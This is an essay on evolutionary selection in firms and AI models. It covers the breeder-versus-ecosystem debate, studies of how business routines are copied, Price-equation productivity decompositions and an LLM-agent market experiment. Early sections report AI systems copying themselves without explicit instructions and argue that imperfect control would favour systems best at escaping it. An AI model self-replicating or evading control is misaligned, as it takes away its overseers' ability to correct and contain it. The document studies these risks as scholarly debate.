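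Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list the ways it can fail. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This shows that people can keep control of selection without understanding how inheritance works, but they can still cause accidents. Potato breeders, for example, sometimes produced poisonous varieties.

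### One breeder or many

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. They distinguished two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the criteria. An example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and which has produced parasites and parasites of those parasites.

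The three think that even breeding AI may go wrong, because developers choose models for cognitive ability, which may affect whether people can control them, while farmers chose animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control would favour the systems best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only play chess, so it is a weak precedent for a model that can write programs and use other computers.

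They also argue that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When models are open, users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for obedience, and then online platforms select for engagement, criminals for the ability to attack, and markets for quick release.

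Boudry answers that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. They bred in many directions because they wanted different things, and he argues that similar variety in what people want from AI makes it less likely that all models will converge on selfishness. He accepts that people may select for harmful traits, as tobacco companies did when they designed addictive cigarettes, but he blames that harm on the companies' pursuit of profit rather than on blind evolution.

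The tobacco example weakens his point about diversity, because many independent companies can all want the same harmful trait if it is profitable. Whether the selectors' preferences diverge, as with dogs, or converge, as with cigarettes, matters more than whether we call the result breeding or ecology. The family trees of open models show some convergence, for instance towards English, but that is not evidence of a shift towards selfishness.

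Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They propose checking whether a system can copy itself, whether changes persist in the copies, how variants arise, what selects among them, and which outside resources the system can reach. The selection pressures they list include market performance, test scores and user engagement. Under this approach, a company's products could face strong selection in the market while the company still controlled all copying.

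### Breeding for the wrong target

Boudry made a shorter version of his case in *PNAS* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also pointed out that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could make the ecosystem scenario possible, and called for precaution. They did not return to Boudry's point about many breeders.

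In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that breeders had always judged animals by outward traits. He added that precaution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He and Friederich had earlier used nuclear energy to show that competition and safety can coexist, but here he used it to show that a society can be too cautious. The two uses are compatible, but the second is a reminder that nuclear companies did not compete freely.

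A mathematical model helps to show what can go wrong when selectors misjudge what they are selecting. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, imagine a population whose members choose between two actions. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and only members whose action suits that state have offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share choosing each action matches the probability that the action will succeed. If it does not, the lineage loses this much growth per generation:

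R = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

- p is the probability that the first action will succeed.
- f is the share of the lineage that chooses the first action.
- R is the loss in the expected logarithm of growth.

If the first action succeeds 80 per cent of the time but only half the lineage chooses it, R is about 0.19. The lineage's typical growth factor is then about 18 per cent lower than it could be.

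Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing this gap. A population can rely on selection alone, add learning that is passed on, or have its members generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. The third way is the fastest if learning works well enough. But if the test for "best" wrongly rewards a half-and-half split, trying more variants brings the lineage to that split sooner, and the loss of 0.19 remains. Selection by actual results may correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly.

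Foresight therefore helps only if the selectors measure the right thing. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on developers and customers being able to recognise undesirable traits before they spread. Firms do not always manage this with their own practices because, as Nelson observed, they find it hard to measure how a practice affects profit. However, Lo and Zhao's model supports Hendrycks less than it might seem to, because it measures success by growth, while he fears that the AI models that spread most will be the harmful ones.

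### What counts as success

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states more exactly what would make AI models a Darwinian population. The evolving units are whole trained models and their lineages, while the training of a single model counts as its development, like an animal's growth. Four conditions must hold:

1. Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, design, training methods or data.
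2. Changes to what they inherit make lineages differ in which situations they can tell apart.
3. The better a lineage is likely to perform in use, the more likely people are to keep it, copy it or build on it.
4. People judge the performance of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

The third condition fails to the extent that luck decides which models people choose.

To predict where selection will lead, Dalla Riva adds stronger assumptions. The tasks must stay roughly the same for a while, and a model's success must depend on its own performance, not on how common its type is. Selection then favours models that make the distinctions their tasks require. If users need to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, models that can do so will tend to leave more descendants. Hendrycks's argument also uses Lewontin's conditions but predicts selfishness rather than greater accuracy, because the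 two arguments differ over what makes a model successful.

Markets easily violate the stronger assumptions. The first good programming model may be worth much more to its maker than the tenth, even if both perform equally well. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for laboratory populations of very small models than for populations of commercial models. In an experiment with such a laboratory population, selection reduced average error weakly but persistently.

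### Borrowing between lineages

Boudry and Friederich have another reason to doubt that selection will shape AI as it shapes organisms. Companies often combine ideas from several earlier products, including their competitors', and AI developers share improvements widely. This mixes the lines of descent, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens selection. Dalla Riva thinks the same borrowing is mostly compatible with an evolutionary account, since it can speed up the search for better models without changing what counts as better.

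The disagreement is easier to resolve if one specifies which population is under selection. Suppose one of ten laboratories finds a training method that makes users spend longer talking to its models. If the others can't copy the method, that laboratory gains customers, and the trait spreads as its market share grows. If they all copy it within a month, the trait spreads to every new model, but there is little selection between laboratories because none gains an advantage.

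Borrowing can therefore weaken Hendrycks's explanation while making his prediction come true sooner. Boudry and Friederich's argument is reassuring only if competitors borrow mainly desirable traits, or at least drop harmful ones once they notice them. A trait that makes models safer could spread as quickly as a harmful one if competitors thought it worth copying and could copy it accurately.

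## How accurately business routines are copied

A routine can spread through an industry only if enough of its copies keep whatever made it profitable. Suppose 100 plants in a very large industry use a better way of scheduling work. Plants that use it increase in number by 10 per cent a year, while the rest don't increase. After a year there are 110. If 10 of them have lost the advantage, because a new plant misunderstood the method or an old one let it lapse, 100 are left and the method hasn't spread. If more than one in eleven (9.1 per cent) lose the advantage each year and don't regain it, the method dies out, even though every plant that uses it properly outgrows its competitors.

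In general, a rare routine spreads only if

u < 1 − 1/f

- u is the share of copies that lose the advantage in each period.
- f is the growth factor of the routine's users, when the rest of the industry has a growth factor of 1.

A 2 per cent advantage therefore survives only if fewer than about 2 per cent of copies lose it, whereas a 50 per cent advantage can survive even if up to a third of copies lose it.

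The calculation includes old plants as well as new ones, because a plant has to keep copying its routine from its own past as staff leave and managers lose interest. Only losses of the advantage count, so a plant can paint its walls a different colour if the colour doesn't affect the advantage.

### Copying inside a company

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that the performance of comparable units in the same company often differed by a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of ten. These gaps suggest that good practices do not spread by themselves even within a single company, where copying ought to be easiest because units have no legal reason to keep secrets from one another.

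Gabriel Szulanski studied 122 transfers of 38 practices within eight companies, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente. The practices ranged from procedures for developing software to a method of calculating costs. He told the companies to leave out anything one person could do alone, so that the practices would resemble Nelson and Winter's routines. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it, and a third party. He got 271 back in total.

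The respondents rated how difficult each stage of the transfer had been, from the decision to go ahead until the practice became normal. They also answered questions about nine possible obstacles. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, a method that weights the obstacles and the measures of difficulty so that the two totals match as closely as possible. The totals had a correlation of 0.87. A larger weight means that the obstacle contributed more to the match:

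| Obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks the knowledge to use the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody fully understands why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The company does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The recipient doesn't trust the source | 0.09 |
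| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient is bad at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

In this study, ignorance contributed more to failed transfers than the motivational problems managers usually blame, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of other people's ideas. The negative weight oddly implies that units which are good at retaining practices had more trouble. Szulanski suggests this is because he surveyed them only four to eight months after they started using the new practice, when such units may still have been holding on to the old one.

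Szulanski's main calculation could use only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, though the three largest obstacles kept their order when he repeated it with 142. More seriously, the same people rated both the obstacles and the difficulty, so somebody with bad memories of a transfer may have given everything a poor rating. The study also can't be used to estimate what proportion of copies fail, which the threshold requires, because Szulanski had asked for transfers that showed signs of difficulty and abandoned ones were hard to find.

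If he is right about the obstacles, a routine isn't copied with the same accuracy everywhere. A unit that already does similar work may copy it much more accurately than one that doesn't.

### Copying before understanding

A company that doesn't know why a practice works can't tell which parts it can safely leave out. "Replication as Strategy" (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) discusses this problem in companies that grow by opening many similar outlets. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) explains the article's main concept, the "Arrow core", named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. It is the full and correct specification of everything in a business that is worth copying, and of the places where it would work. No company has this specification. A company may instead have a template, a working example such as a successful shop, which approximates the core but also includes features that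 don't matter.

Winter and Szulanski recommend copying the template as closely as possible and adapting it only afterwards. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer*, Szulanski says that companies that copy only what they think is important later find that they left out something essential and copied things that were useless or even comical. Intel, for instance, copied a door that led to another building at the original plant but nowhere at the new one.

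Exact copying also makes faults easier to find. A German chemical company copied its processes exactly at a new plant in Thailand but still ran into trouble. Because the processes were the same, its engineers could quickly trace the trouble to a difference in the water. If they had adjusted the processes for local conditions, they would have had to investigate every adjustment as well.

Intel's experience suggests how much exact copying can matter. In one generation of chips before Copy Exactly, its factories needed about a year to reach equivalent yields (the proportion of good chips). Even the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect. Under Copy Exactly, two new factories matched the development plant's yields from the start. When a fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, engineers checked the few known differences between the plants and within a week traced it to a mistyped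 setting in the recipe.

In the talk recorded by Stanford eCorner, Barrett admits that the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they want to adjust each plant to get the best out of it.

The best evidence for templates, or working examples to copy, comes from Rank Xerox, the European arm of the copier company. Jensen and Szulanski (2007) studied it over eight years, in which it tried three times to transfer practices to units in 15 countries. The units had a template in the first and third efforts but not in the second, and only the second failed. Top management supported all three equally, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Because all three efforts took place in the same company, differences between companies can't explain the result. But three efforts is a small sample, and something else may have changed between them. Szulanski mentions that employees sometimes feign enthusiasm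 until management moves on to its next project.

In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, a separate analysis of 122 transfers, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice made it harder to move across borders, though they had expected it to make the move easier. The cause could also run the other way, since people struggling with a practice have more reason to change it.

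### Franchises that depart from the plan

Franchises offer larger samples, because many owners receive the same template and decide how closely to follow it. In *Growing through copying*, Szulanski and Jensen (2008) studied master licensees, who buy the right to build a national network of outlets, in 23 countries. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, the company was Mail Boxes Etc., which gave each licensee a 52-week plan with 335 steps. Szulanski and Jensen compared how many steps the licensees followed with how many outlets they opened.

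The average licensee followed only about half the steps in the plan. Following another 33 steps, a tenth of the plan, was associated with 20 more outlets over eight years. Following the whole plan rather than half was associated with 163 more. The estimate of 163 may depend heavily on the statistical model if few licensees came close to completing the plan.

The Austrian licensee thought his market was too different for the American plan and recruited better-educated franchisees who could innovate. They expected higher returns, which his changes didn't deliver, and the network grew slowly. The Canadian licensee also had doubts about the plan but copied it exactly for four years before adapting it. His network became the second largest in the company.

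Unlike the units in Szulanski's earlier study, which often lacked the knowledge to copy a practice, these licensees had written instructions. They could have followed more of the plan but thought they knew better. Writing a routine down therefore doesn't guarantee that people will copy it accurately. The business survived without half the steps, which suggests that many of them mattered little, though Jensen points out that nobody knew for certain which ones.

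*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen, 2012) examined the failure of franchise outlets rather than their growth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* describes an earlier version of the study, which covered nearly 2,500 outlets of an American franchise that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. The outlets all opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 of them closed in that period, after an average of 3.4 years.

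Headquarters recommended 12 products and the share of revenue that each should bring in, from 36 per cent for the first to 2 per cent for the last. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix. An outlet was twice as likely to fail if its departure was larger by one standard deviation, a measure of how much outlets typically differ. The risk also doubled if the share of its sales from products not on the list was one standard deviation higher. The comparisons accounted for an outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

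The researchers thought unusual customers were unlikely to fully explain the unusual sales mixes, because outlets with those mixes also tended to sell products that weren't on the list, which an owner has to choose to do. But an owner in trouble may try new products out of desperation, and allowing for past growth removes only part of that problem. The researchers also had no data on costs, so they couldn't tell whether some departures made the surviving outlets more profitable. They measured the routines only indirectly, through what the outlets sold rather than how the staff worked.

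If the result holds, selection removes bad copies as well as bad routines, as Nelson thought it must when practices are unstable. But it maintains a template slowly. Fewer than 5 per cent of the outlets closed, so even an outlet at twice the average risk had about a 90 per cent chance of staying open. Training and inspections probably do more to keep outlets alike.

### When local changes pay

The same research also offers some support for adapting routines. The benefit of following the Mail Boxes Etc. plan faded after eight years, and BYU News reports that serving local tastes then became more important. The first Starbucks bars imitated Italian ones so closely that they played opera, had no seats and did not serve skimmed milk. Szulanski cites Starbucks as an example of copying first, but the company might have stayed small if it had not then dropped what Americans disliked.

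D'Adderio (2014) describes a dilemma for a company that doesn't fully understand its template. The company needs to copy the template exactly, but the longer it puts off changes, the more it may lose by not adapting to a new place. It loses little by waiting if the new market resembles the old one, but a lot if customers stay away from the first day.

Winter and Szulanski's advice also assumes that a company can find a good template before it expands. The furniture chain IKEA kept changing its template as it expanded. Anna Jonsson and Nicolai Foss found that IKEA kept its broad concept almost the same everywhere but let stores vary things like marketing and prices, then used what the stores learned to revise the common format. So a company can copy some parts of its business closely while experimenting with others.

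Franchisees can also produce improvements that headquarters hasn't thought of. The Big Mac, for example, came from a McDonald's franchisee in Pennsylvania, and the company then copied it across the chain. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* finds that franchisees who rely on their own resources exchange knowledge directly with one another, which creates pockets of different practice. Earlier researchers had treated such departures mainly as mistakes.

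Departures from a template can therefore be harmful on average even though a few are very valuable. The franchise studies measure the average, which is what an individual owner needs to know. For the whole chain, one success like the Big Mac may earn more than many failed experiments lose, as long as headquarters notices it and can get the other outlets to copy it.

### How long a taught practice lasts

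In most of these studies, the people who copied accurately may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. An experiment in India avoids this problem because researchers chose textile plants at random to receive help from consultants, who taught practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to the plants nine years later for *Do Management Interventions Last* (2020).

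The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Common explanations were that managers had left or that directors lacked time. The plants still used significantly more of the practices than the control plants, so the teaching had a lasting effect. Many practices had also spread to other plants of the same firms, but few had spread between firms.

If the plants lost practices at a steady rate, losing half in nine years means losing about 7.4 per cent a year. A practice that would otherwise increase the number of its users by 10 per cent a year would still spread, but slowly. Its users would become 1.18 times as numerous in nine years, compared with 2.36 times without losses. A practice that would otherwise increase them by less than about 8 per cent a year would decline.

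This estimate may be too pessimistic. Plants may have dropped the least useful practices first and so lost less than half of the benefit. Copying within firms also made up for some of the losses. But few practices give a firm an advantage as large as 8 per cent a year, so somebody probably has to keep teaching many of the good ones.

The importance of individual managers also counts against the idea that routines belong to the firm as a whole. In the Indian plants, a practice could disappear when the manager who looked after it left. McDonald's can replace its staff and keep the ketchup consistent because it has manuals, training and inspectors.

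### Firms founded by former employees

Employees who leave to start a competing firm are well placed to copy their old employer's routines, because they have years of experience, have performed the routines themselves and know others who do. Reydon and Scholz, however, deny that firms reproduce.

The economist Steven Klepper traced the founders of early American car makers back to their previous employers. Firms whose founders came from leading car makers, such as Olds Motor Works, tended to survive longer than other new firms. Many also stayed near their parent firms, which helps explain why the industry concentrated around Detroit. Parent firms and their offspring resembled each other in success, as Lewontin's third condition requires, but this doesn't prove that the offspring inherited routines. Olds may have attracted able people who would have done well wherever they had worked before.

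The sociologist Damon Phillips came closer to observing the routines themselves in his study of Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. Founders whose previous firms had women in leading positions were more likely to promote women in their own. A law firm can make money with or without female partners, so this resemblance suggests copying rather than separate adoption of whatever was profitable. However, lawyers may also have chosen employers who shared their views.

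Phillips also found that a parent firm was more likely to fail after a lawyer left to found a new one. A routine depends on people, and the founder can't work in both firms at once, so a law firm loses some of its own ability when it reproduces.

### Copying weights and copying know-how

Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original intact. A computer can also check that the two files are identical, so *u* in the threshold formula is practically zero and even a tiny advantage can spread.

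The know-how for producing a model is much more like a business routine. A training recipe covers which data to use, how to filter and mix them, and what to do when training goes wrong. Some of it is written down in code and documents, but some is in the judgement of people who have done it before. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and a report on its methods but not the training data or code. Anyone with enough computing power could run an exact copy at once. To make such a model themselves, people had to reconstruct the missing data and code, and Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to do so.

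Szulanski's obstacles probably apply to training large models too. A group that has never trained one may not understand what a report leaves out. Even the original laboratory may not know which parts of its recipe matter, because it can't afford to repeat a large training run without each part in turn. If so, it has the same reason as Intel to copy its last success closely. Employees can also carry the know-how to a new firm, as in the car industry. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI.

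Businesses are beginning to write routines as instructions for AI agents. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, folders of instructions and programs that an agent opens when a task requires them. A firm could write down how it handles customer complaints and give the folder to a thousand agents running on the same model. This would remove the largest obstacle in Szulanski's study, because each recipient would have the same knowledge as the source.

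Copying the folder would not reveal why the routine works. The folder contains only what somebody thought to write down, and the routine may also depend on an employee who corrects the agents' mistakes. A competitor that obtained the folder might have different records and customers, and no such employee.

The behaviour also depends on the model that reads the instructions, so a firm that changes models keeps the text but may lose part of the routine. Firms can therefore try a version of Peter Klein's experiment of replacing a whole workforce at once. For example, a firm whose AI agents handle complaints can replace all of them overnight, keep the instructions, and measure how much of the old routine survives.

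## Selection between firms and learning within them

Firms copy routines imperfectly, let some lapse and improve others, so an industry's progress comes from both learning within firms and selection between them. With data on individual firms, researchers can separate the two effects using the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for populations of any kind.

### The Price equation

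Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the trait under study, here a firm's productivity, meaning its output per worker.
- Δz is the change in a firm's own productivity between two dates.
- z̄ is the industry's average productivity, with each firm weighted by its share of the workforce, and Δz̄ is the change in that average.
- w is a firm's fitness, here its later share divided by its earlier share. A firm that goes from 20 to 25 per cent of the workforce has a fitness of 1.25, and one that closes has a fitness of 0.
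- w̄ is average fitness, which is 1 in this case because the shares add up to 1 at both dates.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and productivity, which is positive if productive firms tend to gain share. Divided by w̄, it measures selection.
- E(wΔz) is the average of fitness times improvement. Divided by w̄, it measures learning within firms.

Suppose an industry has three firms:

| Firm | Earlier share | Later share | Fitness | Earlier productivity | Later productivity |
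|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 10 | 10.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 12 | 12.2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 15 | 15.4 |

Average productivity rises from 11.60 to 12.32, a gain of 0.72. If the shares had changed but each firm's productivity had stayed the same, the average would have been 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 12 + 0.25 × 15 = 11.95, so selection accounts for 0.35 of the gain. Learning accounts for the rest, which is the sum of each firm's improvement multiplied by its later share, or 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.37.

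The names "selection" and "learning" fit the two terms only loosely. The covariance would be just as large if firm C had grown only through luck. The learning term also includes forgetting, so the Indian textile plants that dropped half of their new practices would have lowered it. If members reproduce, Δz is the difference between parents and offspring, so the learning term also includes any tendency of copying to shift a trait in one direction.

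### American factories and shops

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth. Lessons from Microeconomic Evidence*, did similar arithmetic on the US Census of Manufactures. The studies they reviewed suggest that the conditions for selection were present. Productive plants tended to stay productive, the persistence that Winter had found missing from Friedman's argument. Unproductive plants were more likely to close, even compared with plants of the same size and age. Turnover was also high. Between 1977 and 1987, plants that opened or grew added about 49 per cent to manufacturing output, while plants that shrank or closed subtracted about 34 per cent. Most of this movement of output was between plants in the same narrow industry.

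New plants need a separate term in the Price equation. A plant that closes has a fitness of 0, but we can't calculate a new plant's fitness without an earlier share to divide by, and it has none unless we know which older plant it descends from. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan therefore calculated the effect of "net entry", which increases when new plants are more productive than the industry average or when closing plants were less productive than average.

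Their preferred method also multiplies each plant's improvement by its earlier share instead of its later one. For the three firms, this gives 0.39 for learning. Selection is still 0.35, so the two add up to 0.02 more than the actual change in productivity. The method corrects this by adding a cross term, which is each firm's change in share times its change in productivity, summed across the firms. The cross term is −0.02 because firm A improved most and also shrank. Their second method uses the average of the earlier and later shares, which splits the cross term equally between the two effects and gives 0.38 for learning and 0.34 for selection.

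These differences hardly matter for the three invented firms, but they matter a lot for American manufacturing. In the average industry, output per combined unit of labour, capital and materials rose by about 10 per cent in the decade. The two methods divide the rise as follows, with plants weighted by output:

| | Improvement within plants | Shifts between existing plants | Cross term | Net entry |
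|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Average shares | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |

If net entry counts as selection, then selection produced 35 per cent of the growth by the average-share method. With earlier shares, selection's contribution depends on how the cross term is classified. In the Price equation, this term is part of learning, which leaves 18 per cent for selection. Counting it as selection instead gives 52 per cent for the same plants over the same ten years.

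A positive cross term means that the plants which improved also grew, and it's not obvious whether to credit learning or selection. Suppose two firms of equal size both have a productivity of 10. In the first year, one of them improves to 12. In the second year, its market share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as customers notice. Average productivity has gone from 10 to 11.2. A Price decomposition over the two years attributes all 1.2 to learning, because the firms were equally productive at the start and so there was no difference for selection to act on. A year-by-year decomposition attributes 1.0 to learning and 0.2 to selection. The annual version is closer to what happened, but annual figures contain more noise.

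The choice of weights also matters. Using the earlier-share method, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that improvement within plants produced 45 per cent of the growth in output per hour when they weighted plants by output, and 77 per cent when they weighted them by hours worked. The cross term was 37 per cent with output weights and −14 per cent with hours weights. The steel industry illustrates why the results differ. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985, and many of the mills that shrank became much more productive. Such a mill loses share of hours but may well keep its share of output.

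Mistakes in the records can produce the same pattern. If a plant overstates its hours in the first year and reports them correctly in the last, its productivity seems to jump while its share of hours falls, so the figures exaggerate learning. Averaging the shares reduces this error, but it also hides real changes like those in steel.

In bad years the results can depend heavily on how productivity is measured. For 1977–82, which ended in a severe slump, the earlier-share method attributes −9 per cent of the growth in combined productivity to improvement within plants, but 122 per cent of the growth in output per hour.

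The contribution of net entry varies little with the method of calculation, at 25 to 31 per cent for the decade, but it depends on the length of the period. In the studies that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan reviewed, plants that would close within a year held 2 per cent of American manufacturing jobs, and those that would close within ten years held 28 per cent, so entry and exit appear to matter little in annual studies. A plant that opened in 1978 also had nine years to improve by 1987. The decade's figures count that improvement as entry, so some of what looks like selection is learning by young plants.

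The results for shops were very different from those for factories. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006), the same three economists found that virtually all the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones. This may be the strongest evidence for selection in the literature, but the data track shops rather than firms. If a chain perfects a format and then opens a hundred branches, they count as a hundred successful entrants in shop-level data, but as one firm that grew or learned in firm-level data. Hodgson and Knudsen would call this successor selection, provided the branches copy the chain's routines.

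### Do productive firms grow faster?

If selection works as Nelson and Winter supposed, productive firms should earn more, invest more and grow faster than their competitors. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested each link in large samples of Italian and French industrial firms (*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, 2010). Productive firms earned persistently higher profits, but productivity and profit predicted growth only weakly, and in some cases there may have been no relationship. In the replicator equation, this would mean that the constant *a* is close to zero.

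Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2013), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found much the same in French, German, British and American manufacturing. Learning within firms contributed more than selection, and large firms did most of the learning. Selection had more effect on small and medium-sized firms. Growth also depended more on changes in a firm's relative productivity than on its level. This fits the large cross term in the American data. It is also a problem for the Price equation over long periods, because the covariance term uses only a firm's productivity at the start.

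The figures on closures and growth can both be right. Markets seem better at removing the worst plants than at enlarging the best, presumably because a plant that can't pay its bills has to close, whereas a profitable firm may be content with its size. Penrose made a similar point about the motive to expand. This kind of selection raises the average by removing the bottom of the distribution, and it depends on new plants to replace those that close.

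Even the closures depend on demand as well as productivity. Most data record a plant's revenue rather than the number of units it makes. Suppose two plants use the same labour and materials. One makes 110 units and sells them at 0.90 each, and the other makes 100 and sells them at 1.00. By revenue the second looks slightly better (100 against 99), although the first is 10 per cent more efficient. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries with separate data on prices and quantities. Efficient producers tended to charge less, so revenue figures mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and made both look weaker than they are.

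Efficiency helps a plant survive, but so does being able to charge more. The market selects for profit, so efficiency spreads only to the extent that it is associated with profit. Better measurement doesn't solve this problem. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two common revenue-based measures and found that they relate to growth and survival in similar ways but give importantly different estimates of how well an economy allocates its resources. The direction of these findings is more reliable than the percentages.

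### A market of AI agents

Unlike studies of industries, an experiment can control what the market pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built populations of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question.

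Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. There were two markets:

- **Accuracy market:** a wrong answer cost 500. An agent had to get four answers in five right to break even.
- **Token market:** each token of output cost 1, and errors cost nothing. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, went bankrupt in the fifth round.

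An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the program randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or how they were doing, so they could not learn. The population could therefore change only through selection and the rewriting of prompts.

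Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time. They also ran a neutral condition without money, in which two randomly chosen agents left each round and descendants of randomly chosen agents replaced them.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
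| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market selected only on token use. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes (the correlation between the two was 0.82), so a market that removed the wordy agents also removed the accurate ones. By the end, prompts contained phrases like "You are a silent calculator". In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and accuracy would be negative. Similarly, the market for firms selects for profit, and it favors efficiency only because efficiency is correlated with profit.

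In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without selection. On its own, this rise would have been statistically significant (p = 0.039), but it was not after Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted for the twelve tests they ran (p = 0.117). It still deserves attention because they accept that they can't rule out a mutation bias. When a model rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add advice, such as working step by step, that makes the next agent more accurate whether or not anyone selects for accuracy.

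Subtracting the neutral populations' 29-point rise from the accuracy market's 57-point rise does not isolate the effect of selection. The neutral populations replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average, so rewriting had far more opportunities to act in the neutral runs. The accuracy market's final accuracy of 94 per cent was significantly higher than the neutral populations' 67 per cent, but the difference in token use, 443 against 383, was not significant.

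The token market is better evidence of selection. Any bias in the rewriting seems to favor longer answers, so selection had to overcome it. The lineages also suggest selection. The token market replaced almost exactly as many agents as the neutral runs did, but in eight of ten runs the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Biased rewriting can change what prompts contain, but it doesn't explain why one family would displace all the others.

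This is a concrete example of Hendrycks's argument about competition, but a limited one. The researchers used one model and one kind of task, tuned some of the settings in a pilot, and built a token market in which customers keep paying for wrong answers indefinitely. Real customers who can check an answer would stop paying, while those who can't or don't check are more like the customers in the experiment. Most real AI systems do charge for tokens or limit them.

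### When learning and search outrun selection

The agents in that experiment depended on selection because they couldn't learn. Lo and Zhao calculated how much time a population saves if it can. In their example, the chance that one of two actions succeeds shifts permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new odds, and the rest still follow the old ones. The table gives the average number of generations needed to get rid of 99 per cent of the growth lost through outdated behaviour:

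| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus search with one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus search with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection is slow mainly because the right behaviour starts out so rare. Its carriers gain on the others by about 8 per cent per generation, so a group that starts as one in 10,000 needs some 114 generations to reach half the population. Learners can move towards the right behaviour without waiting for the rare type to multiply. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap and passes the improvement on, so after 22 generations a tenth of the original gap is left. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about a hundredth of its original level.

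In each generation, the population searches before it learns. It tries variants of its current behaviour, each closing a random fraction of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best variant and learns from there. Each extra variant helps less than the last, because none can close more than half the gap.

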